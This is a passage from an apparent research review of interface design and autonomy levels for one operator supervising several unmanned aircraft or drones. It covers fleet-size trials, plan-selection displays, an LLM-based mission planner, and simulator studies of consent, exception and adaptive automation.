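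Each drone has three modes. In automatic inspection, it flies between the inspection points, avoids collisions and returns home when its battery is low. In route editing, the operator places waypoints on the Sandtable, and the drone follows them, then returns to automatic inspection at the nearest surface. In manual mode, the operator flies the drone with two sticks, using the picture from its camera.

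Only one drone at a time can be in manual mode. The others keep inspecting, and if something goes wrong they resolve route conflicts, return home or hold position by themselves. If each of fifteen drones could be set to manual or automatic independently, the operator would have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations to remember, and this rule reduces them to sixteen.

To guard against mode errors, the interface shows a change of mode wherever the drone appears. When the operator takes control, a yellow indicator marks the drone on both the Sandtable and a flat map called the Minimap. The word "Manual" also appears on the fleet status board and that drone's control panel.

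The interface handles route editing less consistently, because it shows a drone's progress along its custom route only while that drone is selected. An operator who reroutes three drones has to select each in turn to check its progress. Hiding the routes keeps the Sandtable clear but somewhat reduces system-state awareness.

Pilots who tried early versions prompted several changes to the design. Xu and colleagues first wanted the Sandtable to be the only workspace, but pilots also needed a stable overview and a compact list of alerts, so the team added the Minimap and the status board. When the operator selected a drone, early prototypes centred the Sandtable on it, rotated and enlarged the view, and then followed the drone as it flew. This got the operator to the drone quickly, but pilots reported that it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. The final version zooms and centres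 more gently and puts a marker above the selected drone.

The complaint makes sense for anyone supervising several aircraft. A view that turns with drone 7 is ideal for flying drone 7, but it moves the other fourteen to new places on the table or off it. The operator then has to find them again after handing drone 7 back. Software that changes the view takes over part of the operator's job of directing attention, though this does not count as automation on most autonomy scales.

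### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore, used FleetScape to inspect five simulated buildings with 18 surfaces and 532 inspection points. Each flew three seven-minute sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The order of fleet sizes varied, so practice should not have favoured any one of them. Xu and colleagues asked SAGAT questions three times in each session: during normal flight, during a loss of satellite positioning, and during a loss that coincided with drones returning to land. After each session the pilots filled in the Bedford and SART scales.

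| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (SAGAT, out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (SAGAT, out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness as rated by the pilot (SART) | 7.67 | 6.1 | 4.83 |
| Workload (Bedford, 1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The clearest change is the fall in awareness of drone status between five and ten drones. This score came from questions about how many drones had stopped working automatically, why they had stopped, and how many more would probably stop within a minute. From ten drones to fifteen the score fell by only 0.02, which is negligible given the standard deviation of 0.24 at fifteen. The pilots' own ratings of their awareness kept falling from ten drones to fifteen, even though most of the measured loss had occurred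 by ten.

The chance of a positioning failure rose in proportion to the number of drones, so a pilot with fifteen had more faults to deal with as well as more drones to watch. This is realistic, but it means the study cannot separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of more faults. Ten very reliable drones might be easier to follow than five unreliable ones.

Awareness of mission progress held up better, though the perception part of the score is doubtful. It rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the scanned surfaces that build up on the Sandtable. But pilots were asked which buildings had drones working on them, and with five buildings and fifteen drones, "all of them" is a good guess. Their score for understanding progress, where guessing was harder, fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

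The fall in output per drone also matters less because larger fleets inspected more points in total. Multiplying the average per drone by the fleet size gives about 198 points with five drones, 382 with ten and 482 with fifteen. If each inspection point counts once, fifteen drones sharing 532 points could average at most 35.5 each, so their average of 32.1 was about 90% of the maximum. However, pilots knew less about their drones when they supervised larger fleets.

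Pilots also supervised differently as the fleet grew. One said that with few drones he could plan, sending them to finish the smaller buildings first, but that with many he focused on keeping them all safe and could do little to improve the plan. Another thought manual flying was a bad idea with fifteen drones and preferred to rely on the automation. A third repeatedly ran through a mental checklist of how the drones were spread, which surfaces were nearly finished, any warning sounds, and the batteries. One pilot still planned ahead by setting custom routes before take-off, expecting trouble otherwise.

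The pilots had the same three modes with fifteen drones as with five, but with fifteen they used the manual modes less and increasingly waited for alerts. In practice, the fleet became more autonomous because its supervisor was busy. Designers deciding what to display should therefore consider which modes operators will use under load, as well as which modes the system has. An operator who responds only to alerts learns only about faults the software can detect, so the quality of the alerts matters more as the fleet grows. The pilots' requests included reports of only those errors that need a person, and groups of drones that they could command together.

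Most of the professional pilots thought five drones were realistic for real work, and one said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator." Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from the times they measured, but they treat this as an upper bound. They consider five to ten the practical range, because delays and poor pictures would lengthen every intervention outside the simulator. The drop in status awareness suggests that even ten may be too many where safety depends on knowing which drone is in trouble. The study did not compare the Sandtable with a conventional screen, so the limit might come from the Sandtable, the task or people in general.

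### Choosing between whole plans

If operators with many aircraft have no time to adjust individual routes, designers can give them broader decisions to make. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich designed a display at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, for a fighter pilot who manages several unmanned aircraft (*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, 2026). Planning software assigns and schedules tasks. The pilot supervises the current plan, chooses between alternatives if a problem arises, and edits them if necessary.

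The designers worked with military pilots to describe a plan at five levels of detail. The top level is the mission's expected success rate. The second covers compliance with the objectives and the level of risk, and the third covers the tasks, the timing, the use of resources and the risk to each group of aircraft. The bottom two cover matters such as flight performance and engine condition. Only the top three levels stay on the screen, as bars and icons, and the pilot clicks an icon to see more. An icon is grey when conditions are normal, yellow for a moderate departure and red for a serious one. The design is a compromise between ecological displays, which show every level all the time, and "dark" cockpit displays, which show only what is abnormal.

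In one example, eight unmanned aircraft are flying to attack an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The success rate of the current plan drops and two of its icons turn red. The software offers plans A and B and shows their bars and icons beside those of the current plan, while the map shows in blue and brown which aircraft would attack which target. The pilot can compare the plans quickly and, if there is time, study the timing of each task.

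In one illustration, the bars show 60% compliance, 80% risk and 40% overall success. Ernst and colleagues describe the overall figure as the sum of the two below it, but the numbers fit an average of 60% and the 20% left when risk is subtracted from 100%. If that is the rule, a bold plan with 90% compliance and 90% risk scores 50%, the same as a cautious plan with 50% of each. A hurried pilot who compares only the top bars would see no difference between them. The bars are also easy to misread at a glance because a long bar is good for compliance but bad for risk.

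*Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a workshop in which a first group of users, German Air Force pilots, reviewed the mock-up. The pilots understood the bars and icons but found the risk information too detailed. They wanted more on the map, with layers they could switch on and off. They disliked the written task schedule and asked for something closer to a map.

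The pilots also wanted the aircraft to fly as autonomously as possible. When they did intervene, they wanted to change the plan at a high level, for example by accepting more risk or prioritizing tasks over timing. And they wanted to give the software standing rules, such as a new no-fly zone or an order to keep half the aircraft within a certain distance of their own. If a display only let them accept or reject plans, they could not enter such a rule and would have to keep rejecting plans until one happened to obey it.

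The pilots in the workshop gave their opinions of the layout but did not fly a mission with it, so the workshop could not show whether they would spot a bad plan in time. In earlier simulator studies, airline and drone pilots using DLR's coloured icons accurately identified abnormal system states. Those results apply only partly here, because recognising an engine fault is simpler than judging whether a plan's score is justified.

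### A mission from one sentence

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) automates still more of the planning. The operator types one sentence, such as a request to check whether one of the houses is on fire. A language model at the ground station writes and runs short programs that choose places to inspect from an existing aerial map. Fixed software then divides these places among the drones. A smaller model, compact enough to run on board, examines the camera pictures along each route and reports those that seem to show the incident.

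Fixed software handles the routing because of an error in an early prototype, where the language model wrote that part as well. One model rescaled the coordinates without any notice, which shifted every route. An operator who saw only a confirmation that the mission had started could not have detected the shift.

Sautenkov and colleagues ran 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, three language models and four kinds of incident: burning buildings, wildfires, vehicle collisions and oil spills. The drones located the incident in 244 missions, or 95.7%. This is a strong result for the software, but the requests were fixed sentences, one for each kind of incident, and no human operators took part. The result therefore does not show that typing a sentence is a better way to command drones than drawing routes on a map. Sautenkov and colleagues intend to do a user study next to compare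 the system with manual planning.

An operator could enter one sentence instead of routes, but the simulations suggest they may then have dozens of pictures to sort while a fire burns. Half the missions returned 37 or more pictures, and many of the pictures showed no incident. In the typical wildfire mission, 43% of the pictures were false alarms, compared with 5% for oil spills. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest ranking the reports, merging neighbouring pictures into one report and letting the operator adjust the confidence level required for a report. However, a stricter setting will hide some real fires.

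In five of the 11 failures, the model put no waypoint near the incident during planning. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the onboard model did not report it. An operator might have caught some of the planning failures, because the system shows the waypoints on the map before it sends the drones, and the operator can see when a house has no waypoint. At the In Support level, the operator could then withhold approval, but at the Automatic level the drones would already be on their way. The reporting failures are harder to catch from any display, because the operator has nothing to check if the software never reports the picture.

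Sautenkov and colleagues also found that flight time for a mission with N drones was about 332 + 174/N seconds. Going from two drones to five should therefore shorten a mission only from about 419 seconds to about 367, because every drone still has to fly out to the search area and back. They propose showing the operator such a forecast before launch. It would help the operator decide whether another drone is worth the attention it will take, a decision the FleetScape pilots had to make without a forecast.

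### What small trials can establish

Trials like these are formative, meaning designers run them to improve a design while they can still change it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory planned a five-year programme on this principle, MUSCIT (Multi-UAV Supervisory Control Interface Technology), which began in 2007. It aimed to let one operator at one station control several aircraft on reconnaissance and close air support missions. Its engineers were to repeat cycles of analysis, design, development and simulation.

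A small trial is good at finding common problems. If a fault in the display affects one operator in three, the chance that at least one of six participants encounters it is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. A single case is often enough to justify a change. If a pilot explains that the moving view made him lose track of the rest of the fleet, designers can slow the view down without first running a significance test.

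A trial with six operators will usually miss a rare problem. A fault that affects one operator in twenty has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a group that size. Even if none of the six has trouble, the true rate could be as high as 39%, because at that rate a group of six would still have no trouble about one time in twenty. This hardly matters for a confusing map button, but six clean sessions give almost no reassurance that operators will notice a veto before a weapon is released.

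The design changes between rounds of testing, and often the participants and tasks do too, so an improvement cannot be credited to any one change. Test pilots and enthusiasts may also cope with displays that a tired operator could not manage on an ordinary shift, and a seven-minute trial is too short for anyone to get bored. To find out whether management by consent is safer than management by exception, or whether a sandtable is better than a flat map, experimenters need to keep the task the same, change one thing and measure how often operators make mistakes.

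## Simulator experiments comparing fixed autonomy levels

The simplest controlled comparison is to run a whole simulated mission at one autonomy level and then repeat it at another. Since the early 2000s, a few American laboratories have done this with one person supervising up to four aircraft. Their groups were small, often a dozen people or fewer. The findings conflict, partly because it is hard to change the autonomy level without also changing what is on the screen.

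### Manual control, consent and exception

In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper published the comparison that later researchers usually start from. Twelve people directed one, two or four simulated aircraft in a search for targets, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. A decision aid proposed actions, and for one group the experimenters secretly made it wrong 5% of the time.

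According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, management by consent appeared to produce the highest performance scores, awareness ratings and trust with up to four aircraft. When the aid was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft grew, but it fell less when the operator took an active part in planning. A likely explanation is that management by consent requires the operator to look at each proposal, while this is unnecessary under manual control and optional under management by exception.

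The awareness result is weaker because it consists of ratings. A 5% error rate also produces few errors to measure. An operator who receives 20 proposals will encounter one error on average and has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of encountering none.

Ruff and his colleagues ran a second study in 2004, and two papers from the same MIT laboratory describe its outcome differently. *Automation Architecture* cites both studies as evidence for the advantage of consent. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2007), write that the second study found no difference between the levels. It is safest to treat the advantage of consent as a single result that may not have been replicated.

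Cummings and Mitchell also object that both studies applied one autonomy level to everything above basic flight control. The experiments therefore cannot show whether any benefit of consent comes from choosing routes, choosing targets or both. The display also showed different messages at the two levels, so an operator may do worse under exception because of the loss of authority or because the announcement is easy to overlook.

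Requiring operators to approve a plan does not guarantee that they check it, and approval given by habit offers about as little protection as an unused veto. *Automation Architecture* describes experiments by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which software proposed plans for four, six or eight unmanned combat aircraft and the operator could accept, reject or replace them. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators began accepting them automatically, and they attacked more non-targets under the higher levels of automation. The final design limited each operator to four aircraft.

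An experiment on pilots, which did not involve a fleet, provides some support for keeping a person in the firing decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Tracking error was highest under manual control. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, so leaving them one decision seems to have kept them more alert to their other tasks. It is uncertain whether one decision per aircraft would also help someone supervising four aircraft, since four sets of decisions could overload the operator.

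### Four degrees of help with one schedule

The MIT group tried to avoid the first ambiguity by varying only one function, the support for keeping four aircraft on schedule and firing their weapons. Flight control was fully automatic, and navigation support stayed the same throughout. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) first reported the experiment, which also produced the waiting-time figures that Cummings and Mitchell published in 2008. At least four publications draw on the same 12 participants, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence.

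The participants were students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel, with an average age of 26. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each used one version of the display in two half-hour sessions, run at about four times real speed. The aircraft had to strike a list of targets, each within its own time window. Unexpected events, such as a new threat or a cancelled target, disturbed the plan seven times in one session and 13 times in the other, where some came in clusters of two or three within a minute.

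The operator could ask to move a target's time window. A request made at the last moment had no chance of approval, and one made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed.

| Condition | Level on the ten-level scale | What the software did | What the display showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Kept the times up to date | A table of arrival times and time windows for the next four targets, with the next action due |
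| Passive | 2 | The same | The same information as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | 4 | Predicted busy periods and suggested which target to delay | The timeline, with busy periods in full colour and everything else muted; suggestions alongside |
| Super-active | 6 | Armed and fired the weapons | The timeline, with a veto box beside the aircraft up to 30 seconds before each action |

With seven events, people did about equally well with every version. With 13 events, scores fell, and people using the active version did worst. The effect of the extra events was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the overall effect of automation level fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.076). Compared directly, the passive and active versions did differ significantly in the 13-event session (p = 0.027). However, only three people used each version, so one struggling participant could have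 lowered a group's average considerably.

The logs contain a convincing explanation of what went wrong. In the busy session, people with the active display requested an average of 27 delays, compared with five among those who had only the table. The display marked every predicted clash in the same striking way, though a clash forecast for five minutes ahead was likely and one forecast for 15 minutes ahead was doubtful. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally probable. The suggestions also dealt with only one clash at a time, so following a suggestion could create another clash later.

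In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee attribute the operators' absorption in the schedule to the lack of a stopping rule, a point at which the operator accepts a plan as good enough and turns to something else. The display did not mark such a point. It also showed operators the problem that requesting a delay would remove, but not the late arrivals the delay might cause.

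Overloaded operators coped in one of two ways. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four and missed six targets. He left one aircraft circling a target for nearly five minutes without noticing that it had stopped following the plan, and eventually sent two aircraft home so he could manage the other two. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that an easy way to park an aircraft safely would be worth including on the display.

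### The evidence for automation bias

Mitchell and colleagues report that operators using the super-active version of management by exception did best on several measures but also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. These mistakes happened when a message in the chat window removed a target from the list and the operator let the attack go ahead. Operators using this version had more time to watch the screens and scored highest on questions about the current situation, although the difference in scores also fell short of significance (p = 0.084). They were no better at questions about what would happen next.

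Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as automation bias. The operators understood the situation well but were content to let the computer fire, and did not check its actions against the updated list. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even where it improves overall performance, and may be better suited to reconnaissance.

The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busy session, and the differences between versions were not significant. People with the manual table also made more of these errors than people with the passive or active timeline. The manual group fired every weapon themselves, so trust in automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes. They may have missed the chat message while reading a table of times. Some of the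 super-active group could have missed it too, since the veto box would not show a reason to veto if the cancellation appeared only in another window.

Settling this would take a far larger experiment. In the busy session, each participant had about three chances to hit a cancelled target, or about nine in total for each version of the display. To reliably detect a drop in such errors from 20% to 10% with a better display, researchers would need roughly 200 chances for each version. Designers who don't want to wait could take the easier step of putting the cancellation in the veto box.

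### When the level and the display change together

The MIT conditions form a series on the ten-level scale, but the steps between them are different kinds of change. Moving from the manual table to the passive timeline changed only how the information was presented, and the software made no more decisions than before. If the passive group had done much better, readers could easily have credited the second level of automation for an improvement that came from the clearer display.

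The active version introduced both recommendations and muted colours, and either change could explain its poor results. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the colours caused much of the problem, so the result is evidence against one visual design and only weak evidence about automated advice.

Comparing the passive and super-active versions is the fairest test of authority in this experiment, because both used the same timeline and differed mainly in who armed and fired. The displays also differed slightly, because the super-active version needed veto boxes. In the busy session, the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

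This also helps explain the apparent clash between the MIT results and Ruff's. Cummings and Mitchell treat their active version as the nearest equivalent to management by consent, but it produced the worst performance in their experiment, while management by consent produced the best in Ruff's. The active version advised the operator to request a delay, which other people might refuse, and left the arming and firing to be done by hand, rather than proposing an attack and waiting for approval. It is therefore closer to Advisory than to In Support on the PACT scale, and the two experiments disagree less than their labels suggest.

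The MIT group then varied the display while keeping the operator's authority the same, which the first experiment had not done. Fifteen new participants flew the same scenarios, with a plain dashed outline around possible clashes instead of the muted colours. One of the three versions of the display had only this timeline, and the other two added StarVis, a small figure for each aircraft.

A grey rectangle meant that an aircraft's schedule had no problems. Triangles extended from its left side for late arrivals and from its right side for clashes with other aircraft. A triangle's position showed the priority of the targets affected, and its height showed how many there were. The operator could tick a box beside a target to see, in yellow, what would happen if a request to delay it succeeded.

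In the local version, ticking a box changed the figure for that aircraft only, while in the "quasi-global" version it showed the effects on all four aircraft. People with the local version scored significantly higher than both other groups (p = 0.004). The quasi-global version gave more of the information a perfectly rational planner would want, but people who used it did no better than those with the bare timeline. They also ticked and unticked the same boxes about twice as often, an average of 18.2 times against 8.7, apparently because they could not work out what had changed.

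The two StarVis versions provide the clearest evidence in the series that the display matters independently of the autonomy level. The software made the same kind of forecast in both and the operator made the same decisions, yet the results differed a good deal. Comparing StarVis with the bare timeline isolates the display's effect less well, because StarVis also calculated consequences that operators using the timeline had to work out themselves.

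Cummings and colleagues report that awareness followed the same pattern as performance, but their measure made this almost inevitable. Observers rated awareness from events such as flights into threat areas, waiting at targets and missed targets, which are largely measures of performance. The questions operators answered during the first experiment were a better test of awareness.

The second experiment also showed that warnings of late arrivals deserved more attention than warnings of clashes. The highest-scoring participants requested fewer delays (a correlation of −0.55 between requests and score) and corrected more late arrivals (+0.55). A late arrival guaranteed a missed target, whereas a clash meant only that the operator might be busy. The original active display had nevertheless made clashes the most visually prominent.

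A US Air Force Research Laboratory study of switching between the cameras of two distant aircraft also confounded autonomy level with display. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe three ways of making the switch. In the first, the picture changed without a transition. In the automatic version, the view pulled back from the first aircraft in half a second, stayed high above the new one for two seconds and descended to its camera over another five. In the semi-automatic version, the operator could look around from the high viewpoint, at about 12,000 feet, and chose when to descend.

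The flying transition helped people decide where to point the new camera, even though it delayed the picture by several seconds. The results favoured letting the operator control the high view. But the semi-automatic version let people stay at that height as long as they liked, while the automatic version gave them only two seconds. Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that a longer automatic pause might work equally well, in which case the benefit would come from having time to look rather than from having control.

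### Routing, task allocation and mixed levels

The same laboratory ran a longer series of experiments on fixed autonomy levels between 2008 and 2013. Its simulator, ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), let the experimenters set the level of each task separately. Ruff and Calhoun's summary gives the direction of most effects but few figures.

In the first study, Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had participants handle routing tasks at three levels of automation while supervising either one aircraft or three. Participants took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking the routing software's work, which sometimes contained mistakes.

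The study had only six participants, but the problem is plausible. If each aircraft flies for 120 seconds between interventions, lengthening each intervention from 20 seconds to 30 cuts the fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can handle, from seven to five. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that a highly automated display needs to communicate the software's reasons efficiently. In practice, that would mean showing the constraint that decided the route, so that the operator can check that constraint instead of retracing the whole route.

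In the next experiments, the operator had two tasks when new pictures were needed, first assigning the work among the aircraft and then rerouting them. Each task could have low automation, with many manual selections, or high automation, with the software doing most steps. This produced four combinations, two with similar levels and two with mixed levels.

People completed both tasks faster when the tasks had similar levels of automation. The level of one task also affected other tasks, and high automation seemed to give people more time to deal with incoming images. Participants had found the workload fairly low, so the researchers repeated the study with more frequent and harder tasks. Participants again performed better on several tasks when the levels were similar.

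Ruff and Calhoun interpret the second result as evidence of mode errors. This is plausible, but operators who knew which mode was active could also have worked more slowly or poorly, because each level had its own sequence of selections and switching between routines takes effort. Asking operators during the run "Will the software reroute aircraft 2 by itself?" would separate the two explanations.

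Either way, the finding matters for any scheme that sets the level task by task, as the PACT contracts do, because choosing the best level for each function separately can produce a combination that is worse to use than its parts. This is a reason to keep levels similar for tasks the operator does one after another, such as assigning a search strip and routing the aircraft to it, and to accept differences between tasks the operator rarely does in succession.

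This rule is hard to apply. Ruff and Calhoun ask what would make two levels equal across different tasks. For example, listing three possible routes and listing three possible task assignments both count as offering alternatives, but judging the assignments may require far more knowledge of the mission. They also do not know whether small differences between levels cause trouble or only large ones, because the experiments compared extremes.

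The study with the heavier workload also varied how often the routing software was right. Participants with high automation became complacent and missed a routing error that followed a series of correct routes. The software's reliability made less difference to participants who did more of the work themselves. A later version required participants to inspect the route on the map instead of only confirming its settings, and also varied the reliability of task assignment. Again, the automation level of one task affected performance on others.

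Another run of the experiment, with 12 participants, included personality questionnaires, and its performance results were similar. People who scored high on a trait labelled "Emotion" routed aircraft more accurately at both levels, but assigned tasks more accurately only when assignment was highly automated. With a dozen people, several traits and many measures, some significant relationships will appear by chance, so these results do not justify fitting the autonomy level to an operator's personality.

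### The dispute over awareness

Experiments with six or 12 people are too small to settle whether more automation makes operators less aware. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As automation takes on more of a task, performance should improve and workload should fall while the automation works, but when it fails, performance should suffer more than it would with less automation.

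The pooled results fitted the prediction. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down, −0.24 for workload and −0.29 for situation awareness. The trends for workload and awareness were weak, and results differed considerably between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it and rose in two, while no effect was found in the other four.

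Ranking the conditions also leaves out how much better one was than another, so a designer cannot tell from these figures whether an operator will lose one second or one minute recovering from a failure.

The 18 experiments included the MIT scheduling study and the Air Force routing study of 2009, and neither supports the general pattern. The MIT study was counted as showing no relation between automation and either routine performance or awareness. In the Air Force study, routine performance got worse with more automation. The evidence for the lumberjack effect thus comes almost entirely from other kinds of work. The effect may still hold for supervising several aircraft, but it has been poorly tested there.

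The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, a finding that bears directly on displays. An operator who still has to choose must build up some understanding of the situation, and that understanding is useful when the software stops. Average performance after a breakdown was a striking −0.90, but only two of the six experiments that included this shift measured it.

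Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) doubted the value of basing design on such data because, in their view, complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They preferred to develop principles from close study of the work itself.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test in a full nuclear control-room simulator, where licensed crews worked through realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

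Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection is that the automation did not fail. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. In this experiment, the software that helped crews follow procedures kept working, and the fault was a valve in the plant's pressure relief system that would not close. More help from working software should, if anything, make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

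Supervisors of several aircraft face both equipment faults and automation errors. If the camera on aircraft 3 fails and the planning software correctly reassigns its search strip, the situation resembles the stuck valve, and high automation may be purely beneficial. If the planner misreads the fuel state and sends aircraft 2 to the wrong strip, this is the kind of failure that worries Wickens. An experiment that includes only equipment faults will make high autonomy levels look safer than they are.

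In their reply, Wickens and colleagues also challenge the awareness measure, which asked crews how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They would have preferred questions about current values, as in SAGAT. They add that only eight crews took part, that the study did not measure routine performance to compare with the failures, and that the crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation.

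These objections greatly weaken the claim that awareness improves with automation in real work, but they do not show that the study supports the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues say only that the effect's application to complex workplaces "remains an open issue". They concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in such settings, so they have no strong evidence of their own about awareness.

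Research in other control rooms makes it even harder to draw a simple conclusion. *Impact of Automation* (2015), a study of railway signalling by Balfe and colleagues, found that perceived workload fell as automation rose, during both disruption and normal running. Performance was also most consistent between people at the highest level, which matters to an employer who must rely on average operators as well as good ones. Balfe and colleagues still thought a middle level might bring much of the benefit at lower cost and complexity.

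Hocraffer and Nam (2017) reviewed 27 papers on interfaces for managing swarms of unmanned aircraft. They concluded that raising the swarm's autonomy generally lowers the operator's workload and improves awareness, and that letting users adapt the interface to themselves and the mission also helps. The apparent conflict with the 2014 result comes from a difference in what was compared. An operator steering many aircraft at a low level of autonomy has no attention left for the wider situation, so some automation can only help. The harm that worries Wickens comes later, when the software has taken over the choices and then makes a bad one. Because it covered complete interfaces, the review also cannot separate the effect of autonomy from that of better screens.

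More recent research has not settled the question. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) still describes the literature on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies finding unsuitable levels of workload and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving. Neither Ruff's comparison nor the MIT scheduling experiment appears to have been replicated in 2025 or 2026. The comparisons of consent and exception most relevant to designing a station for four aircraft are therefore about twenty years old and tested a few dozen people.

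## Simulator experiments in which the autonomy level changes during the mission

The scheduling and routing experiments kept each task at one autonomy level throughout a session. On a real mission, a level that suits a quiet half-hour may not work when three aircraft need attention at once. Changing the level in flight could give operators help only when they need it, but they would then have to keep track of which tasks are theirs. Researchers have tested both adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level, and adaptive automation, in which the system does.

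### Triggers and announcements

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list triggers a system can use to change the autonomy level, including mission events, the operator's performance, physiological signs and the predictions of a model of the operator. A system can combine several of these. The table lists the three most common triggers alongside the operator's own choice.

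| Trigger | What the system needs | What the announcement should explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's choice | A control that is quick to reach | That the change has taken effect | Choosing takes time, which a busy operator lacks |
| Measured performance | Enough recent events to score | Which task fell below the threshold | Help comes after performance has dropped |
| Physiological signs | Sensors and calibration for each person | That the system has inferred high workload, and how confidently | The same signs can have other causes |
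| Mission events | A list of events and responses, prepared in advance | Which event occurred and which rule applied | The list omits unforeseen events and ignores how busy the operator is |

In every case the operator needs to know the old and new levels, who or what made the change, why, and which duties have moved. The duties are the easiest to leave out. Suppose three routing requests have been waiting for 20 seconds, and the system moves routing for aircraft 2 from In Support to Direct Support. The message "Aircraft 2: Direct Support" is accurate, but the operator has to remember what Direct Support means. A better message would be "Three requests waiting. Aircraft 2 will now turn unless you cancel," which makes clear what will happen if the operator does nothing. A lasting label beside the aircraft, like the word "Manual" in FleetScape, helps an operator who missed the message.

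A conspicuous announcement can also distract people from other changes on the display. In a preliminary experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 16 people watched a map on which icons occasionally moved. They noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working on pictures from an aircraft, but only 13% of those that happened when a ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. The flash may not account for the whole difference, because the stopped vehicle also gave people something to do. Still, it would be sensible to delay a non-urgent change of autonomy level while another alert is active, and to temporarily mark anything that moved during the alert.

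### Help for people who miss changes

In the main experiment, missed map changes triggered the change in autonomy level. Another 16 people, aged 18 to 28, each supervised one unmanned aircraft and one ground vehicle in twelve five-minute missions. They identified 20 targets in the aircraft's pictures, dealt with seven stops by the ground vehicle, answered radio calls and pressed the space bar whenever they saw an icon move on the map.

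In the manual condition, participants did everything themselves. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. Participants received a spoken and written message when the software was available.

| Average result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
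|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed, second half of mission | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 after the mission | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive automation both gave much better results than manual work. The manual score on the awareness questions was 29.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that overloaded people left many unanswered. Adaptive automation was also significantly better than static automation on icon moves and workload, though not on the awareness questions. Parasuraman and colleagues treat this as the important result because it seems to show that adapting the automation has a benefit beyond that of having automation at all.

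However, the two conditions were almost identical in practice. In both, the software came on at the same point and stayed on to the end. The adaptive condition differed only when a participant did well enough not to need help, which happened in four missions out of 64. Even if people had noticed every icon move in those four missions, the average would have risen by less than four percentage points, but the observed difference was 15. Excluding the participants who had gone unaided also did not change the statistical results. Something else must have produced most of the difference, perhaps chance or participants' expectations. The experiment is therefore good evidence for automated target identification but weak evidence for adapting it.

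The trigger was also unreliable because it depended on only four events. An operator who notices half of all icon moves on average will notice one or none out of four about 31% of the time, and so get help by chance. Scoring more events would make the trigger more accurate but delay the help. The software never returned the task to the operator, so the experiment did not test the more awkward change, when an operator has to resume work from the automation.

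### Performance, the clock or the operator

The Air Force Research Laboratory again used the ALOA simulator to test both increases and decreases in autonomy. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) lists four tasks: task allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control. Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues changed the autonomy level only for image analysis. The system raised the level when performance across five types of task got worse and lowered it when performance recovered.

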